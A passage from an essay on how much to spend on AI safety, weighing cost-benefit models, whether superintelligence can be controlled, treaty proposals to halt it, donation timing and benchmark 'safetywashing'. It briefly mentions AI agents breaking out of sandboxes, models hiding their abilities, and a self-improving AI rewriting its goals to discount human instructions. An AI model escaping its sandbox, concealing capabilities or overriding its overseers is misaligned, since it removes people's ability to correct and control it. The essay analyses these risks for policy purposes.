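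Slowing capability research as well would lower the risk by less than one more percentage point at that cost to customers. In this model, then, a company can support safety research without slowing capability research. This changes if capability research uses more than about 64% of the computing power, because taking some away then causes less delay. But Gan's figures rest on the same kind of productivity assumption as his other paper, and some safety research also makes models more capable. Lashkari's objection is therefore weaker for research than for rules about testing and release.

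Lashkari also distinguishes a known risk from deep uncertainty, in which people cannot agree even on the probabilities. One response is to choose the policy that does best in the worst plausible case. Whether this rule justifies spending more depends on what that case is. It justifies a large budget if the worst case is a high risk that research can reduce. If research cannot reduce the risk, the best choice under the rule is to spend nothing, because spending would only make people poorer before the catastrophe.

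In Jones's model, society chooses one spending rate for the whole period, but a real government could change its budget as evidence arrived. Suppose a ten-year programme has an even chance of being useless, and the first year will show whether it is. A government that stops after a failed first year pays for 5.5 years on average instead of ten, and loses nothing if the programme works. Being able to adjust spending favours starting soon, because a government that waits learns nothing about the programme. It also favours starting with less than Jones's headline sums, and including research on how to measure whether safety work is effective.

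### What the money would have to achieve

We can avoid many of the model's assumptions by asking how much a given budget would have to lower the risk to be worth spending. At $10 million each, the lives of 340 million Americans are worth $3.4 quadrillion. An extra $1 billion is therefore worth spending if it lowers the chance of extinction by at least 1 in 3.4 million. The table applies this test to several budgets over ten years, without discounting.

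| Budget over ten years | Reduction needed, in percentage points | As a share of a 1% risk | As a share of a 5% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| $18.5 billion (the listed donors' 2026 total every year) | 0.0005 | 0.05% | 0.01% |
| $185 billion (ten times as much) | 0.005 | 0.5% | 0.1% |
| $1 trillion ($100 billion a year) | 0.03 | 3% | 0.6% |
| $3.1 trillion (1% of GDP) | 0.09 | 9% | 2% |
| $49 trillion (15.8% of GDP) | 1.4 | More than the whole risk | 29% |

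Increasing the donors' 2026 total tenfold would be worth the cost if it removed one two-hundredth of a 1% risk. Someone who puts the risk at 1% would have to be very pessimistic about safety research to reject the increase. The test also leaves out lives outside the United States and any smaller accidents the work would prevent.

Jones ends his slides by saying that spending $100 billion a year, about a third of 1% of GDP, is straightforward to justify. It is justified if ten years of such spending would remove 3% of a 1% risk. A reduction that large is plausible, but he gives no direct evidence for it, and in his own baseline the same spending would remove only about 1% of the risk. Spending 1% of GDP would be justified if it removed about 10% of a 1% risk, or 2% of a 5% risk. People who put the danger near the surveys' median could reasonably support spending that much if they also thought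 the field could use the money well.

The test applies to a whole budget, so a programme could pass even if almost all of its benefit came from the first few billion dollars. A government should therefore ask what the additional money would buy before each increase. If the budget grew in steps, the government could compare the answer with what the previous step had achieved.

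## If control may be impossible, is safety work still worth funding?

People who want more money for AI safety often stress how hard a superintelligence would be to control. Taken far enough, this argument undermines the case for funding, because if no method of control could ever work, looking for one would be futile.

Yampolskiy wants evidence that the problem is solvable "before investing resources into trying to solve it". CSER's researchers reject the claim that safe AI is impossible, but accept that if it were true, the money should go elsewhere.

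Yampolskiy's rule suits computer science, where a student can sometimes show in an afternoon that a new problem contains the halting problem. In other fields, requiring proof that a problem is solvable before funding work on it would have stopped a great deal of useful research. Doctors were paid to look for treatments for childhood leukaemia before anyone had proved it was curable, and the Wright brothers showed that powered flight was possible by building an aeroplane that flew. Finding out whether superintelligent AI can be controlled is itself a long research project that needs funding.

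Research could still lower the risk if control can't be guaranteed, and more money could speed up that research if it is now too slow to achieve control in time. The forum post *What would we do if alignment were futile* gives a deliberately rough example, which assumes that progress grows with the square root of spending. Raising annual global spending on alignment from $100 million to $2 billion would then let researchers do 22 years' work in five. The writer considered $2 billion unrealistic at the time, but the donors on Manifund's list expect to give nearly that much to AI safety in 2026. On the same assumption, another tenfold increase would make research only about three times as fast.

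Research on control is worthless only if control is strictly impossible, meaning that no discovery could achieve it. Nobody has shown that it is, but it can't be ruled out either, so funders have to account for that uncertainty when they set budgets.

### How doubt changes the budget

Jones's model can represent this doubt through the mitigable share, φ. Suppose we don't know φ, but think there are only two possibilities. Either control is possible and enough spending would remove the whole risk (φ = 1), or control is impossible and spending would remove none of it (φ = 0). If *q* is the probability that control is impossible, the expected risk after spending *x* is

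q · δ0 + (1 − q) · δ0 · exp(−αNx).

This is Jones's formula with 1 − *q* in place of φ. The risk is linear in φ, so only the average value of φ affects the best budget. The best budget is therefore the same for someone who thinks there is a 50% chance that control is impossible as for someone who is sure that half of the risk is removable. In Jones's baseline, that budget is 15.8% of GDP a year. If the probability of impossibility is 80%, the average φ is 0.2 and the best budget falls to 5.9%. If the probability is about 88% or more, the best budget is zero.

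The corrected model, which counts all ten years of costs, gives roughly these budgets, as yearly shares of GDP:

| Probability that control is impossible | 2% risk | 5% risk | 10% risk | 20% risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 6% | 16% | 23% | 30% |
| 50% | 0 | 8% | 16% | 23% |
| 80% | 0 | 0 | 6% | 13% |
| 90% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 6% |
| Probability above which the best budget is zero | 41% | 76% | 88% | 94% |

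Someone who is more than about 99% sure that control is impossible should spend nothing on trying to achieve it, however great the danger. For anyone less sure, serious doubt about control reduces the amount worth spending, but that amount is often still large.

The table makes the doubtful assumption that the danger is equally great whether or not control is possible. Suppose the two cases are equally likely, and the risk is 9% if control is impossible but only 1% if it is possible, because companies would then probably learn to control the AI anyway. The overall risk is still 5%, as in the second column. But research can remove only the 1% risk, and only if control is possible, so it lowers the overall risk by at most half a percentage point. In the corrected model, that reduction is too small to justify any spending, whereas the table gives 8% of GDP. A high estimate of the total risk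 is therefore a poor argument for research on control if most of that risk comes from the possibility that control is impossible.

A more important assumption is that society sets one budget for ten years and never revises it. Suppose a ten-year programme costs $100 billion a year and has a 90% chance of being worthless because control is impossible. If control is possible, the programme is worth $3 trillion, about the value to Americans of lowering their risk of extinction by 0.09 percentage points. Committing to all ten years would cost $1 trillion for an expected return of $300 billion.

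Now suppose the first year's work would reveal whether control is possible. Society pays $100 billion for that year and has a one-in-ten chance of going on to pay the other $900 billion. The average cost is $190 billion, so the programme is worth starting even though it will probably fail. If the answer took two years, the average cost would be $280 billion, and the programme would still be barely worth starting. If it took three, the average cost would be $370 billion, more than the average return.

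In practice, finding out whether control is possible could take much longer, because years of failure would show only that nobody had found a method yet. This is a reason to favour research that might settle the question over research whose results would be much the same either way.

### What money could buy if control is impossible

Suppose there is a 90% chance that control is impossible, but in that case unlimited spending on other measures, such as stopping anyone from building the machine, could still remove a fifth of the risk. The average φ is then 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.28. If the risk is 10%, the best budget rises from zero to nearly 10% of GDP, though much less of it would go to research on control.

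Funders could pay for attempts to prove that control is impossible. During the Manhattan Project, physicists calculated whether an atomic bomb could ignite the atmosphere and concluded that it could not. *If we had known the atmosphere would ignite* imagines the opposite result and asks whether people could prove that alignment is impossible before they build a superintelligence. A convincing proof might do more than any treaty to prevent a race, because a company that expected to lose control of a superintelligence would have little reason to rush to build one.

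But a proof about superintelligence would be harder to believe than a calculation about nitrogen. One commenter on *If we had known the atmosphere would ignite* points out that such a proof would have to rest on assumptions, such as a definition of superintelligence, which people could dismiss as science fiction. The theorem about containment got a lot of press in 2021, but AI companies have since built far more capable systems. A proof could still help researchers decide which designs to abandon, even if it did not persuade the companies to stop.

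Sawsan Haider, a philosopher who believes the impossibility arguments succeed, wants to redirect safety work rather than end it. Haider's *The Impossibility of AI Containment* defines complete control as fully predicting an AI's actions and ensuring that it meets safety requirements in every possible scenario. Haider argues that people should give up on that goal and put their computing power, time and funding into detecting unexpected behaviour and limiting the damage. This would include monitoring systems while they run and having people review their decisions.

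This is sensible for present systems, and safety researchers already do much of it, but whether it would help with a superintelligence is less clear. Haider also argues that a self-improving AI might rewrite its goals to give less weight to human instructions. A monitor that detected this would be useful only if people could still stop the machine. If stopping a superintelligence is also impossible, people have to detect the problem early, while the systems are weaker, and be willing to stop development when they see the warning.

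### Proposals to prohibit superintelligence

MIRI and the campaign group ControlAI would rather stop before that point. MIRI expects human extinction if anyone builds a superintelligence with anything like present methods and understanding. ControlAI's *Superintelligent AI* states, "No method exists to contain or control such a system." Both claims are about what people can do now, so neither depends on a proof that control will always be impossible. ControlAI wants to stop anyone from developing superintelligence anywhere, and reports support from more than 125 British and more than 30 Canadian lawmakers. Its founder, Andrea Miotti, called on governments not to wait for "another warning shot" (Miotti (2026), in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*).

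On 23 September, the day Miotti's article appeared, American lawmakers unveiled a bill to ban superintelligence (Barrett, 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*). According to *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary by the bill's sponsors, Sanders and Casar, it would also pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency had rules in place, and offenders could face up to 20 years in prison. The ban would cover any system that matches people across a broad range of tasks, a much lower bar than superintelligence. The agency would also supervise the destruction of any superintelligence. If control is impossible, that power would come too late, so the bill's protection would depend on stopping companies before they build one.

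A national ban would not stop other countries. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, estimate that if the United States paused alone, Chinese companies would catch up in about six months. They work for MIRI and have drafted a treaty, which the United States and China would lead. Its main terms are:

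- Nobody may train an AI using more than 10^24 arithmetic operations. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025, took about four times that.
- Inspectors must approve and monitor training runs that use between 10^22 and 10^24 operations. Smaller runs are free.
- Anyone with more than 16 leading AI chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, must keep them in a monitored facility.
- Governments ban research that would advance AI towards superintelligence, and check compliance through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence work.
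- People may go on using existing AI and developing narrow systems, such as self-driving cars.

The ban on research is the most controversial term, but a limit on computing power would lose its effect over time without it. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that each year, better algorithms cut the computing power needed for a given level of ability to a third of what it was. At that rate, a system that needs a hundred times the legal limit today could be built within the limit in a little over four years. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) adds that governments may also want to ban research that would make cheating easier, such as research on training one model across many scattered computers.

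Even this treaty would leave a lot for safety researchers to do. Scher and colleagues suggest that it should last until alignment researchers have a record of solving the field's problems over several years and experts agree on which methods would work for superintelligence. This would give researchers time to achieve control if it is possible, but if it is impossible, those conditions would never be met and the halt would have to be permanent. Some people worry about stopping AI for too long, but in *Live disagreements with people around me*, Grace (2026) thinks people are unlikely to forget about anything so valuable.

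Scher and colleagues admit that the political will for their treaty does not exist. They designed it for a world in which AI could not yet do much AI research, and warned that governments would otherwise have to control how people run existing models as well as how they train new ones. METR found that AI is probably already speeding up research at Anthropic, which suggests that a treaty signed now would need these more intrusive controls.

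### Could a halt hold?

The main objection to a halt is that it would not last, because each country could gain by secretly breaking the agreement. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models this problem for two countries, one six months behind the other. They agree to pause AI development for three years, but both keep adding computing power, which doubles every six months.

In arbitrary units, each country gets 2.5 from the pause before paying for monitoring. It gets 1 from an open race, and 3.2 if it cheats and its rival notices too late. If the rival notices in time, both countries return to the race. If the chance of timely detection is 32%, cheating is worth 0.32 × 1 + 0.68 × 3.2, or about 2.5, so a country no longer gains by cheating.

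Inspectors must find a secret project before the weaker country uses it to catch up. They have less time to do so as the pause goes on, because the capability gap stays the same while a project that starts later has more computing power and closes the gap faster.

| Month of the pause | Time a secret project needs to catch up | Cost of enough monitoring | Value of the pause after that cost |
|---|---|---|---|
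| 0 | 12.0 months | 0.86 | 1.64 |
| 12 | 8.6 months | 1.20 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 months | 1.46 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 months | 1.80 | 0.70 |

After 18.9 months the pause is worth less to each country than the race, so neither will keep it going. If monitoring cost twice as much, the agreement could not start at all. Halving the cost of monitoring would make the pause hold until month 31.8, when too little of the three years would remain for a secret project to catch up. Funding can therefore help by making inspections cheaper before anyone signs. Requiring both countries to do the same safety research during the pause extends it to 25.5 months, because the pause then removes more of the danger.

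Gan chose these values to illustrate the mechanism, so the dates are not forecasts. They also don't fully measure safety, since a country that cheated despite the monitoring would still succeed 68% of the time. The countdown comes from the growth in computing power during the pause, so a treaty that also limited chip production would slow it, though it would be harder to negotiate.

Joe Carlsmith works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (Carlsmith, 2026), he argues that research is much harder to police than chips, so any chips that escape inspection become more dangerous as algorithms improve. He also fears that halting AI development could concentrate power in a few governments or let authoritarian states get ahead. But he still wants governments to build "the brakes", so that they can stop if they get stronger evidence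 that they need to. He argues that refusing even to prepare to stop amounts to planning to die in any scenario where continuing would kill everyone.

AI companies have strong reasons not to stop by themselves. According to Quartz, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in a January 2026 essay that nobody inside the race can be trusted to slow it down, because AI is such a valuable prize.

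In *Against SURA* (2026), the blogger Scott Alexander supports a global pause, which he calls Plan A. If that fails, he favours Plan C, in which the most safety-minded companies stay ahead, stop shortly before superintelligence and spend their lead (six months, for example) on alignment research, with very advanced AI to help them. They would then release a system they hope is aligned, just before a less careful rival releases its own. Alexander calls this dangerous but finds it hard to think of anything better if a pause is unavailable.

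Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, replies in *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026) that Plan C is the same as racing in practice. He says its supporters, like other racers, speed up AI because they think they are the good side. In *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused* (2026), Mowshowitz also argues that people helping to build something that might kill everyone need a very good reason not to stop, though he thinks the practical differences between the two sides are smaller than they look.

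Plan C works only if control is possible and researchers are close to achieving it. If control is impossible, six months of alignment research delays the catastrophe by six months. Plan C makes sense for someone who thinks a pause is very unlikely and control is merely difficult. MIRI's researchers think control is much too far away to reach in a few months, so they would expect Plan C to fail even if control is possible in principle.

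### Dividing the money

Donors therefore have to choose how much to spend on technical research and how much on a halt. The choice depends on how much the next dollar would change the chance of avoiding catastrophe, not just on which approach is more likely to work. Suppose a halt has a 5% chance of preventing catastrophe and technical research has an independent 30% chance, so catastrophe follows only if both fail. Raising the halt's chance by one percentage point helps in the 70% of cases where research fails, so it adds 0.7 points to the chance of avoiding catastrophe. Raising the research's chance by one point helps in the 95% of cases where the halt fails, so it adds 0.95 points.

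Research is six times as likely to succeed as the halt in this example, but raising its chance by one point is worth only about a third more than raising the halt's chance by one point. If the same money could raise the halt's chance by two points, it should go to the halt. Someone convinced that control is impossible would fund only the halt, or only research if they thought a halt was hopeless instead. Most people are sure of neither and have reason to fund both. *Response to Aschenbrenner's Situational Awareness* takes a similar position from a pessimistic view, arguing that some people should keep working on alignment in case of a breakthrough but nobody should make plans that depend on one.

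Herd and cousin_it (2026) began on opposite sides of this question in *How should we split focus between aligning AI vs. slowing it down?* and revised their statements in reply to each other until they agreed on much of it. Aligning AI and slowing it down also help each other in ways the example leaves out. A halt gives researchers time, and in Gan's model joint research makes a halt last longer. Some projects serve both purposes. For example, a reliable test of whether an AI is hiding its abilities would help a company decide whether its system is safe to run and help an inspector decide whether a country has broken a treaty.

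## What are the strongest reasons against spending heavily now?

Someone can believe that research on control might succeed, or that a halt might hold, and still think this is the wrong time to spend heavily on either. The research may be easier later, the field may be unable to use the money, some of the work may do harm, and other causes may need the money more.

### Waiting until the problem is clearer

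In his July 2014 essay *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk*, Toby Ord asked whether an hour of work does more good early or late. His main reason for waiting was what he called *nearsightedness*, meaning that the further away a danger is, the harder it is to predict its form. Someone might spend ten years making one kind of AI safer, then find that companies had built another kind or that other researchers would have done the same work anyway. Ord thought it quite plausible that research on a specific danger was worth less than a tenth as much in 2014 as it would be later.

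Ord also saw reasons to start early. A movement heading in the wrong direction should find out soon, and a degree earned at twenty can be used for longer than one earned at fifty. An hour spent recruiting people might bring in a hundred hours of work later. Some research also has to be done in sequence. He thought early work on growth or on choosing a direction could be worth ten times as much as usual. He therefore advised building up people, money and influence first, and leaving most of the specific research until later.

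When he wrote this, a survey of experts gave a 50% chance of roughly human-level AI by 2040, which was more than 25 years away. Twelve of those years have passed, and researchers can now study agents that break out of their sandboxes, so nearsightedness is a much weaker reason to wait. It still has some force, because if Yann LeCun is right that language models are a dead end, much of today's safety research concerns the wrong kind of AI.

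In *Broad Timelines* (March 2026), Ord gives a median date of 2038 for AI that could take over the world if it were misaligned, but his 80% range runs from 3 to 100 years away. He doubts that the uncertainty will clear up before such AI arrives, and by then only crude responses would be left. Even if early arrival is unlikely, it can't be ignored, just as a mayor can't ignore a 20% chance that a nearby volcano will erupt next year.

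Some people argue against training researchers, founding organisations and starting new fields because these can take five years or more. Ord replies that he sees a one-in-five chance of such AI arriving within five years, so a project that needs five years to produce results keeps about 80% of the value it would otherwise have. He adds that AI safety is probably more neglected now than it will be later, which makes early work more valuable. Passing a law and setting up an agency to enforce it can take just as long, so the same reasoning applies to policy.

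### Investing first and giving later

A donor might agree that the work is urgent and still want to invest the money for a while. The economist Philip Trammell is known for the general case for patience. The 80,000 Hours podcast interview *Phil Trammell on how becoming a ‘patient philanthropist’* gives the example of $1,000 growing at 5% a year to about $125,000 in a century. A century is probably too long to wait for AI, but Will MacAskill and Tom Davidson argue for a much shorter delay in Forethought's *Should Philanthropists Save Their Money for the Intelligence Explosion?* (2026). They think investments could plausibly grow 10 to 100 times as AI takes off. Donors could then spend most of the money during the intelligence explosion, when AI workers would remove the difficulty of hiring people.

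Anthropic's automated researchers already cost about $4 an hour, so running one day and night for a year would cost roughly $35,000. But models are still poor at judging which safety research is worth doing, and it takes years to train people who can check them. MacAskill himself worries that learning to give well may require real-world experience that AI labour can't speed up.

Manifund's *Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence explosion* (August 2026) reports that in MacAskill's draft, a large donor gives about 5% of their charitable budget before the end of 2029. Manifund argues for 30–50%. Most of its reasons are about time. New organisations need years to work out what to do and to earn trust, and donors have to make grants to learn which ones work. Manifund also objects that handing hundreds of billions of dollars to AI systems to solve alignment sounds like letting AI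 take over.

Its most interesting argument is that waiting could shrink a donor's share of total funding, because other donors' money would grow too. Suppose someone could give $1 billion this year and provide half of all the funding, or wait until the $1 billion has become $10 billion. Many future donors already hold shares in AI companies, so their money would also grow tenfold. If they were then giving $1 trillion a year, the patient donor's $10 billion would be about 1% of the total. This depends on how much of the new money goes to safety. If other donors gave only $20 billion a year to safety by then, the patient donor's share would fall from a half to a third, and waiting would look much better.

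*The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* (Cook and Corlouer, 2022) presents a mathematical model of a single funder that divides its money between research, influence over AI developers, and savings. Preparedness raises the chance of success along an S-shaped curve, so extra work helps little when people are almost unprepared, a lot in the middle, and little again once they are nearly ready. In the model, the funder should usually spend 5–35% of its capital each year, while donors at the time were spending at most 3%. The best rate was highest when the problem was hard and the median arrival date for AGI was 2030. With a hard problem and a median date of 2050, it was only about 5%, because the funder did better to save until it could reach the steep part of the curve.

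The exact percentages are not very reliable. One reader of *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* found it very odd that spending in the model peaks after the most likely arrival date of AGI. Trammell pointed out a problem in how the model handles a last-minute "fire alarm", when funders learn that AGI is close and spend whatever they have left. Cook accepted the criticism and has not recalculated the results, though he still guesses that faster giving makes sense. Even in the older model from *How Do AI Timelines Affect Giving Now vs. Later?*, under which waiting looks better, saving everything is the best choice only if AGI is very unlikely to arrive this decade, and few forecasters would now say that it is.

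Savings in AI shares could also collapse. In *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, Austin Chen (2026) asked a few people with relevant knowledge how likely the leading AI companies are to lose something like 80% of their value within two years. One replied that Claude gave a figure of 10% and that his own guess would be higher, if anything. Another suggested that a crash might not matter much, because it would probably mean slower AI progress and so less need for the money. But organisations relying on those savings would still have to pay their staff.

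A more basic worry is that the savings might come too late. A comment on *Contra MacAskill* quotes Mowshowitz, who thinks that by the time the savings would be spent, people will either have lost already or be winning, with plenty of money available. The intelligence explosion I. J. Good described would also be a bad time to set up a grant programme. There is still a good case for keeping some money in reserve, because nobody knows which methods will work on the systems that matter. But that is a poor reason to delay training people, drafting laws or building institutions, which all take years whatever the budget.

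### More money than the field can use

*How to actually spend billions on AI safety*, a 2026 essay from the blog The Counterfactual, accepts that research cannot absorb the sums donors are promising. Only a few thousand people work on AI risk. At $300,000 each per year, 3,000 of them would cost $900 million, about half of what the listed donors expect to give in 2026. Ten times the donors' total would pay for more than 60,000 people, and nobody could find and train that many quickly.

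The shortage starts with grantmakers, who number only 30 to 60 in the whole field, according to the essay. Three investigators handled the $140 million that Coefficient Giving's technical safety team gave last year, or nearly $47 million each. The field also lacks managers, recruiters, fundraisers and senior scientists, because most of its training programmes produce junior researchers. The Generator Residency, the first programme designed to train other kinds of staff, planned to take 15–30 people in its first group.

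But such shortages partly result from earlier budgets, and more money can relieve them. The essay quotes Julian Hazell, a grantmaker at Coefficient Giving, whose team tripled its staff in a year and roughly tripled its grants. He thinks each dollar still did about as much good as before. He is judging his own team's grants, and a small team is easier to triple than a large one. Still, if the good projects had already run out, we would expect each dollar to have done less good.

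Rejected applications give another rough measure of unmet demand. The UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project turned down more than 740 applicants. Funding them all at its average grant would have cost about £330 million ($440 million). Even if every rejected proposal had been excellent, that would have used less than a quarter of what donors expect to give this year. A budget of tens of billions would need projects that nobody has proposed yet.

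The essay proposes spending the billions on media and politics, where large industries already know how to use that much money. In a Yale poll of spring 2026, only 24% of voters considered AI an important issue, compared with 84% for the cost of living. The essay argues that donors could turn mild support for AI regulation into votes, and compares the costs with those of a blockbuster film ($200–300 million, including marketing) and Barack Obama's 2012 campaign ($1.1 billion).

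The essay makes a better case that politics is short of money than that politics could use billions well. The AI industry spent $105 million on federal lobbying in 2025, while the CAIS Action Fund, which lobbies for AI safety, spent $310,000. The essay also mentions a $125 million political fund linked to OpenAI and $65 million that Meta is spending on state elections. Matching this would cost about $300 million, which is a lot for the safety side but not billions. The companies could respond by spending more. Large sums don't guarantee attention either. *The AI Doc*, a documentary with an Oscar-winning director and very good reviews, sold only about 64,000 cinema tickets in the United States.

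Much of the promised money also can't go to politics. American law bars charities from backing candidates and limits their lobbying, and Anthropic has said its new charitable fund won't lobby or make political donations.

Other causes have grown to the size that AI safety donors now imagine. Manifund's *How to spend 100x more on safety* (2025) puts charitable spending on climate change at about $10 billion a year, but climate groups had decades to build up to that. Some grantmakers are trying to shorten that process. *Non-AI Grantmakers Should Be Pricing In AGI Timelines More Than We Are* says they have raised their spending this year to make the jump to much larger budgets less abrupt. *We need unhobbled donors* argues that individuals should give before the big funders' money arrives and start the neglected projects that those funders will avoid.

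The AI safety field probably can't spend $20 billion well next year, but it could very likely spend more than it does now, especially on grantmakers and training. That spending would also make a larger budget possible later.

### Safety work that does harm

Another objection is that some safety research increases the danger. Training a model to follow instructions more reliably also makes it easier to sell, and the profits pay for more powerful models.

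This may be worthwhile, depending on how much the lost time would have reduced the risk. Suppose a method lowers the chance of catastrophe by one percentage point but brings superintelligence six months closer. If each further year of preparation would have lowered the chance by two points, losing six months cancels out the gain. If a year would have lowered it by only half a point, the lost time adds back just a quarter of a point, and the method is well worth using.

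Ordinary capability research can also pass for safety research. To measure how often this could happen, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, gave each of dozens of language models a capability score that combined its results on standard tests of knowledge and reasoning. They then calculated how closely each safety test's ranking of the models matched their ranking by capability. In the table, 100% would mean the two rankings were identical, and a negative number means that more capable models tended to do worse on the safety test.

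| What the safety test rewards | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|
| Knowing everyday ethics | 82% |
| Avoiding common misconceptions | 81% |
| Giving answers that people like in conversation | 79% |
| Resisting human-written "jailbreak" prompts, which try to get round a model's safeguards | −31% |
| Not flattering the user | −67% |
| Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −88% |

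Ren and colleagues found that about half of the safety tests they studied mostly tracked general capability. A company could improve its scores on those tests just by training a bigger model, and then advertise the result as progress on safety. Ren and colleagues thought researchers applying for grants were similarly tempted to describe their work as safety research. A sudden increase in funding would make that temptation stronger.

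The same results also help show where money is needed. Donors have little reason to pay for improvements that bigger models will bring anyway. But flattery and weapons knowledge both increased as these models became more capable, so somebody has to work on those problems directly. A high correlation also doesn't prove that a particular piece of research was useless. Even if more capable models are usually more truthful, a method might make a given model more truthful without making it more capable.

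Later work suggests that safety is still difficult to measure, though for other reasons too. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, examined four safety tests for AI agents, using up to 22 models from 2024 and 2025. In one of the tests, R-Judge, a model reads records of what agents did and judges whether each was unsafe. A program that always answered "unsafe" would score 0.69 out of 1, which is higher than the scores of five of the 21 models with valid results.

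Three of the tests covered enough models to compare, and they ranked 18 models quite differently. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model, came first on a test of whether agents carry out harmful tasks, but on R-Judge it recognised only 4% of the harmless records as harmless. The harmful-task test measures how much of each task an agent completes, so an agent can look safe because it refuses or because it is incompetent. A donor who judged research by any one of these scores could easily reward work that doesn't make agents safer.

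Some findings are more encouraging. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a survey of how AI agents fail, concludes that safety and capability are only partly correlated, and that training aimed at safety reduced agents' weaknesses by much more than greater capability alone would have. A single method can also improve both safety and capability. *Safin-1* (2026) describes a method for building safety into a model, which lowered the average success rate of jailbreaks and, in the larger of the paper's two models, raised the score on a set of very hard science questions from 65% to 71%. Users benefit from both improvements, but a donor worried about the speed of AI progress might prefer to fund something else.

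Safety work can also give a company a better reputation than it deserves, and donors may pay for work the company would have done anyway. A company already has commercial reasons to stop its chatbot from insulting customers or deleting their files. If a charity pays for this work, the company can spend the money it saves on capabilities. Some safety work might also hide the problem by preventing small accidents that would have led governments to act. It would be wrong to let people come to harm for the sake of a warning, but donors can fund work that makes warnings more visible, such as independent investigations of accidents.

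Mistakes of this kind may be hard to undo. In a discussion of *When is AI safety research harmful*, one commenter disputed that funders can easily stop a research programme that turns out badly. Once people earn their living from it, they have a reason to defend it, and outsiders may not know enough to judge it. This is a good argument for funding programmes in stages, with outside reviewers and an agreed end date. The best protection against the other harms is to pay for work that companies have little reason to do.

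### Would the money do more good elsewhere?

GiveWell, a charity evaluator, recommends charities that can save a life in a poor country for roughly $5,000. At that price, $1 billion would save 200,000 people. With a world population of 8.3 billion, $1 billion of AI safety work would have to lower the risk of extinction by about 0.0024 percentage points to save as many people on average. That reduction is about eighty times as large as the one required by the American cost-benefit test, which values each life at $10 million and counts only Americans.

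| Budget over ten years | Lives it would save at $5,000 each | Cut in extinction risk needed to match, in percentage points | As a share of a 1% risk | As a share of a 5% risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $18.5 billion (the listed donors' 2026 total every year) | 3.7 million | 0.045 | 4.5% | 0.9% |
| $185 billion (ten times as much) | 37 million | 0.45 | 45% | 9% |
| $1 trillion | 200 million | 2.4 | More than the whole risk | 48% |

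Someone who puts the risk at 1% would need great faith in safety research to prefer the second budget to global health. At 5%, the choice is much closer. The comparison with global health may be the strongest objection for charitable donors, because years of careful trials also support programs that save children from malaria, and AI safety has no comparable evidence.

The comparison becomes less reliable as the budgets grow, because global health also runs out of cheap opportunities. About 5 million children under five die each year from all causes. At $5,000 per life, the second budget would have to save 3.7 million people a year, and the cost per life would rise long before it reached that number. The table also leaves out future generations, and including them would favour AI safety. In favour of global health, malaria charities mostly save young children, who have more years ahead of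 them than the average person.

Governments seldom have to choose between AI safety and global health. A finance ministry that cut its AI safety budget would probably not send the money to malaria clinics abroad. *The non-EA argument for increasing funding for AI safety* uses Jones's model to argue that people should pay for AI safety out of self-interest, as they pay for safer roads. They could cut their own consumption to fund it and still give as much to charity as before. The objection is therefore much weaker against a taxpayer who buys fewer luxuries than against a donor who moves money from global health to AI safety.

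Other critics want the money spent on harms that AI is already causing. *How to actually spend billions on AI safety* mentions several, including mass surveillance, sexualised images of real women, pollution from data centres' gas turbines, and chatbots that encourage suicide. These harms have identifiable victims, and governments know how to pass laws about most of them. The two causes compete for money at some funders, such as the OpenAI Foundation, whose "AI resilience" programme has to pay for both.

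In other areas, work on present harms and work on superintelligence can help each other. The Counterfactual argues for a political coalition of parents, workers, environmentalists and people who fear superintelligence, since all of them want to hold AI companies to account. An independent agency that can inspect a company's models would be useful against both kinds of harm. But a coalition built on present harms may get only laws about those harms, such as a rule against sexualised images, which would do nothing to keep a superintelligence under control.

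### When a small probability decides everything

People usually compare a certain benefit with an uncertain one by multiplying the value of each possible result by its probability, which can lead to strange conclusions. Suppose a donor can save 1,000 people for certain, or buy a one-in-a-trillion chance of making 10 quadrillion future lives possible. The second option is worth 10,000 lives on average, so it ranks higher, although it will almost certainly achieve nothing. By this method, anyone could justify spending on a cause by imagining a large enough future. Philosophers use the term *fanaticism* for following such calculations however small the probability gets.

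A 1% risk of extinction is nowhere near that small. People insure their houses against fires that are less likely, and regulators routinely act on much smaller risks of death. The calculations in the table above count only people alive today, so they don't depend on a huge future population.

A critic can reply that the spending should be judged by how much it reduces the risk, which may be very little. If a $185 billion programme lowered the risk by 0.1 percentage points, each $1 million would lower it by about 1 in 185 million. But each taxpayer's contribution to a flood barrier is just as unlikely to save the city, and if people judged every contribution separately and ignored tiny probabilities, they would never build the barrier. It makes more sense to judge the programme as a whole, and a 1-in-1,000 chance of preventing everyone's death is large enough to matter.

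Safety spending may also make no difference to the outcome, whatever the budget. If a programme lowers the risk from 5% to 4%, then in 99 cases out of 100 the outcome would have been the same without it. Someone who gives away thousands of malaria nets, by contrast, can be fairly sure of having saved somebody, so a donor who badly wants to avoid achieving nothing can reasonably prefer the nets. A government that badly wants to avoid a catastrophe has a reason to fund the safety programme instead.

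The objection is much stronger when nobody can say where the probability came from. Engineers can test a flood barrier, but the 0.1 percentage points in the example is a guess. If the true figure is a thousand times lower, the programme is a bad use of money even though the danger is real. *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism* (Greaves and Tarsney, 2023) also notes that the standard case for protecting the far future is about the *present marginal* value of reducing a few risks, meaning what the next bit of effort would achieve. That case can justify spending the next $1 billion without justifying the hundredth.

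### Who should pay?

Some people accept that the work is worth its cost but think the AI companies should pay for it. The companies create the danger and expect to make the profits, so it seems unfair to make taxpayers pay, or charities that could spend the money on saving children.

Ordinary law makes companies pay for harm after it happens, which gives them a reason to prevent it. This works badly for extinction, since nobody would be left to sue. Even a smaller catastrophe could cause damage worth many times what a company owns. If companies are to pay for the worst risks, they have to do it in advance.

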